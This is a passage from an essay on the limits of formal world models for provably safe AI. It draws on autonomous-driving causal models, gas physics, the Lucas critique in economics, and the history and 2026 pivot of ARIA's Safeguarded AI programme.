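A system can check some of its assumptions while it runs. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with weaker guarantees that depend on fewer assumptions. This works if the monitor can detect the problem early enough for the backup to act. Someone must also have thought of the assumption beforehand. For example, designers would install a sensor to detect that a building's ventilation has stopped only if they knew that ventilation mattered.

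### Looking for missing causes

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes using structural causal models to find such conditions systematically. These models describe the environment, context and internal state in which a system can operate safely, and both people and machines can check them. Engineers can use them to trace hazards to their causes and derive safety requirements, as the paper illustrates with autonomous driving.

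Fog, for example, shortens the distance at which a car can detect a pedestrian, and that distance limits the speed from which the car can stop in time. Suppose the car takes 1 second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. If fog cuts the detection distance from 40 metres to 20, the highest safe speed falls from about 67 km/h to 42. An engineer who sees these links in a diagram may also notice that it omits ice, which lengthens the braking distance.

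But the diagram can't show that nothing else is missing. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, point out that better-calibrated probabilities can't recover a hazard the model doesn't represent. When a car turns left across traffic, the most likely future may be an empty crossing, but a pedestrian hidden behind another vehicle can determine whether it is acceptable to accelerate. If the model has dropped the blocked view from its internal state, scoring risks more carefully can't restore the pedestrian later.

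Ma and colleagues also warn that recorded drives show only the results of what the drivers did. If drivers creep forward mainly at blind corners, a model trained on their data may associate creeping with accidents, even if creeping makes blind corners safer. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise finds that accurate prediction isn't enough to establish safety.

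### Different levels of rigour for machines and people

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect one method to produce an adequate model of everything. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
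| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models made by humans |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the safety specification has to hold in every possible world |

The sound abstractions at level 4 are over-approximations that rely on the laws of physics being correct. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The safety specification can then require the system to stay within those domains. This answers doubts about the laws well, but a proof also needs facts about the situation they apply to, such as which objects are in a room and who is about to open the door. Dalrymple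 and colleagues concede that producing and verifying such models would take an immense amount of computation.

A world model can mix these levels, with strict models of sensors and looser ones of people. It can also mix two kinds of uncertainty. The model can give a brake failure a probability if engineers know how often it happens. When nobody knows how likely a passer-by is to turn around, the model can include every possible movement without assigning probabilities, and the proof must hold for all of them. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

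Suppose a delivery robot takes half a second and half a metre to stop, and people near it move at no more than 2 metres per second. If it brakes as soon as somebody comes within 1.5 metres, it will have stopped by the time anyone can touch it, whatever they do. If the brakes fail once in 100,000 stops, the risk of a collision while the robot is moving is at most 1 in 100,000 per encounter. This calculation requires no model of what people want or intend.

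It works because the proof assumes nothing about people except a limit on their speed. Proving safety is much harder for a system that gives advice or sends messages. A reader could respond to a message in almost any way, so a model that allows every response can't be used to prove any message safe. Justifying a model that leaves some responses out requires a theory of how people behave.

Some critics think the world is too complex and chaotic for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. That is correct, but a guarantee can become too weak to be useful. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But making a plan takes less knowledge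 than proving safety, because a planner needs to find only one approach that works, while a proof has to rule out every way the system could cause harm. A planner can also correct its course along the way, and its knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can audit.

Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that a proof based on doubtful assumptions is better evidence than a careful test.

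### Why temperature is a reliable variable

Engineers trust the temperature and pressure of a gas although nobody has simulated all 10²² molecules in a litre. Their confidence comes partly from experiments and partly from a theory of why the details don't matter. In ordinary air, a molecule collides with others billions of times per second, so it soon makes little difference how somebody added the heat. Averages over the molecules also hardly fluctuate, because the relative fluctuation shrinks like 1/√N, which is about one part in 10¹¹ for 10²² molecules. Nearly all the ways of heating a sealed litre of gas to 50 degrees therefore lead to the same pressure, and physicists can show this without listing them.

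The theory also indicates when these variables stop working. A gas rushing through an open valve into a vacuum has no single pressure. At an altitude of 100 kilometres, an air molecule travels roughly 10 centimetres between collisions, so the air around a small object no longer behaves like a continuous fluid. Engineers can check for this in advance by comparing the distance between collisions with the object's size.

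Even for a gas in equilibrium, the argument covers almost all arrangements of the molecules but not every one. If somebody could reverse the velocity of every molecule in a gas that had spread through a room, the gas would gather again in the corner it came from. Nobody can do this with a gas, but in 1950 Erwin Hahn did something similar with atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. The nuclei produce a signal that fades as they fall out of step, and a suitable radio pulse brings them back into step, so the signal returns. A sample whose signal has faded and one that never had a signal both give a reading of zero, but they respond differently to the pulse. So signal strength is not a sufficient description of the sample once such pulses are allowed as interventions.

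### Policies that people can anticipate

Like a gas, an economy has aggregate variables made up of many parts, but its parts are people, who, unlike molecules, try to predict what the government will do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations between aggregates shift when policy changes, because people change their decisions along with their expectations. His examples were consumption, investment, and the trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

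A simplified version of the trade-off, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose that firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected, so that, in per cent,

unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation).

For many years, inflation has varied randomly around 2%, and everybody expects 2%. An economist who records only inflation and unemployment will find that

unemployment = 8 − inflation.

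The government then considers a higher rate of inflation:

| Action | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Economist's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inflation at 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Raise it to 4% for one year without warning | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Raise it to 4% permanently | 4%, once people notice | 6% | 4% |

The economist's model leaves out expected inflation. This is harmless as long as every allowed intervention is brief and unexpected, because such interventions don't affect expectations. A permanent change does affect them, so the theorem that justified leaving the variable out no longer applies. The heater's controller caused the same kind of failure when it also switched off the ventilation. "Raise inflation to 4%" is ambiguous in the same way as "raise total cholesterol".

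Lucas accepted that such models could forecast well in the short run. As a remedy, he and his followers proposed starting from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and deriving people's behaviour from those. In the example, the economist would add expected inflation to the model and make it depend on the government's policy. This requires a theory of how people form expectations, and that theory may be wrong too.

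Some historical evidence supports Lucas's argument. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%, as the trade-off predicts. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%. Expectations weren't the only reason, since the price of oil had also risen steeply. In 1982, the economist Thomas Sargent argued that four European hyperinflations of the 1920s had ended abruptly once governments credibly changed their budgets and monetary policy, and that this caused much less unemployment than the usual trade-off implied.

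The evidence is weaker for ordinary changes in policy. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and reported in 1995 finding almost no evidence that his critique applied in practice. Jesper Lindé showed in 2001 that a common statistical test often fails to detect the problem in samples of realistic size. Glenn Rudebusch offered another explanation in 2005. He found that, in plausible models where people look ahead, American monetary policy had changed too little over the preceding decades to shift the aggregate relations by much. The invented example behaves the same way. If only a tenth of the rise from 2% to 4% feeds into expectations, unemployment falls to 4.2%, and the economist's prediction of 4% is nearly right.

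A stable record is therefore a good reason to trust an aggregate relation for policies similar to past ones, but not for a large change that people can see coming. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million miles of safe driving no longer shows that autonomous cars are safe if human drivers get used to the cars and become more aggressive around them. They add that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so people should assume that conditions will change. A proof about an economy full of AI systems would need its coarse variables to work in conditions that nobody has observed.

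### Can anyone prove something about the real world?

In "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", an August 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a system of symbols, such as a computer program, and not to the world. In his view, the AI threats that worry people most involve systems that are too complex to model physically and whose starting conditions would be hard to measure accurately. He doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

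Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, thinks that many such objections rest on a misunderstanding of physics and engineering. Later that month, in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), he announced a document that would explain how engineers' models are derived from fundamental physics and experiments, and how proofs in those models relate to guarantees of safety. Jobst Heitzig replied in the same thread that people can only prove things about formal models. Since all models are wrong to some extent, he found it unclear what such a proof guarantees. He also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique events such as existential risks, and preferred to reason about the worst case.

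Dickson and Heitzig are right that a proof is always about a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees relative to one. The two groups disagree about how good the models can become. Models of bridges have become very good. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade later. They credit the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too, but the comparison suggests that calculations about a model can make real structures much safer.

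A bridge is easier to model than most things because engineers choose its shape and materials. The same is true of many near-term applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and chips that work only in certain places. They also mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. To prove that such a machine rejects every sequence on a list, one needs only a model of the machine, so Omohundro's argument is convincing for that task. But Dickson's is convincing for sequences that aren't on the list, because proving that the machine can't make anything dangerous also requires a model of what each sequence could do inside a human body.

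Even a machine can behave differently from its model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. Proofs about software normally assume that reading one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged. The model leaves out a variable, the electrical charge in the neighbouring rows, and the attacker's program acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs down to the physics of each component and using devices that reliably reveal tampering. This would rule out known attacks like Rowhammer, but the proofs would still depend on a model of the hardware at some level.

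### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million public programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is testing how far these methods can go. It has changed course considerably since it began with Dalrymple as its director. According to the current programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

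ARIA cut the programme's machine learning research first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected, so the abilities a specialised team would have developed were likely to appear anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the programme's tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of applications that combine software with physical machinery, although first-round projects will run to their scheduled end.

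The applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight funded projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says there that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

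ARIA attributes the shift to the urgency of the threat and the faster feedback from software, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. But the shift does take the programme to systems for which a detailed model nearly exists. A program's code specifies what the program does, apart from the behaviour of its hardware and users. Ammann reports that in an earlier American project, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This supports a guarantee about the helicopter's software, but not about how the helicopter flies.

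ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a broader theoretical plan to develop formal languages that can soundly over-approximate many kinds of systems, and Ammann wants these languages to handle both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. Modeling a partly social system takes a lot of groundwork. For one of the earlier applications, a model of the supply of medicines, a team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Interviews can reveal which variables matter, but they are weaker evidence of how a supply chain would respond to an untried policy.

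Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will increasingly need to trust mainly the specifications and assumptions. Her thesis includes research on how to help people audit these, and on how a regulator could know that a proof concerns the actual system and not another. The thesis also includes plans for monitors that compare observations with the model while a system runs.

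For models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a realistic goal, but it guarantees far less than correctness. The economist's equation for unemployment contains no contradiction and fits all the past data, yet it wrongly predicts the effect of a permanent rise in inflation.
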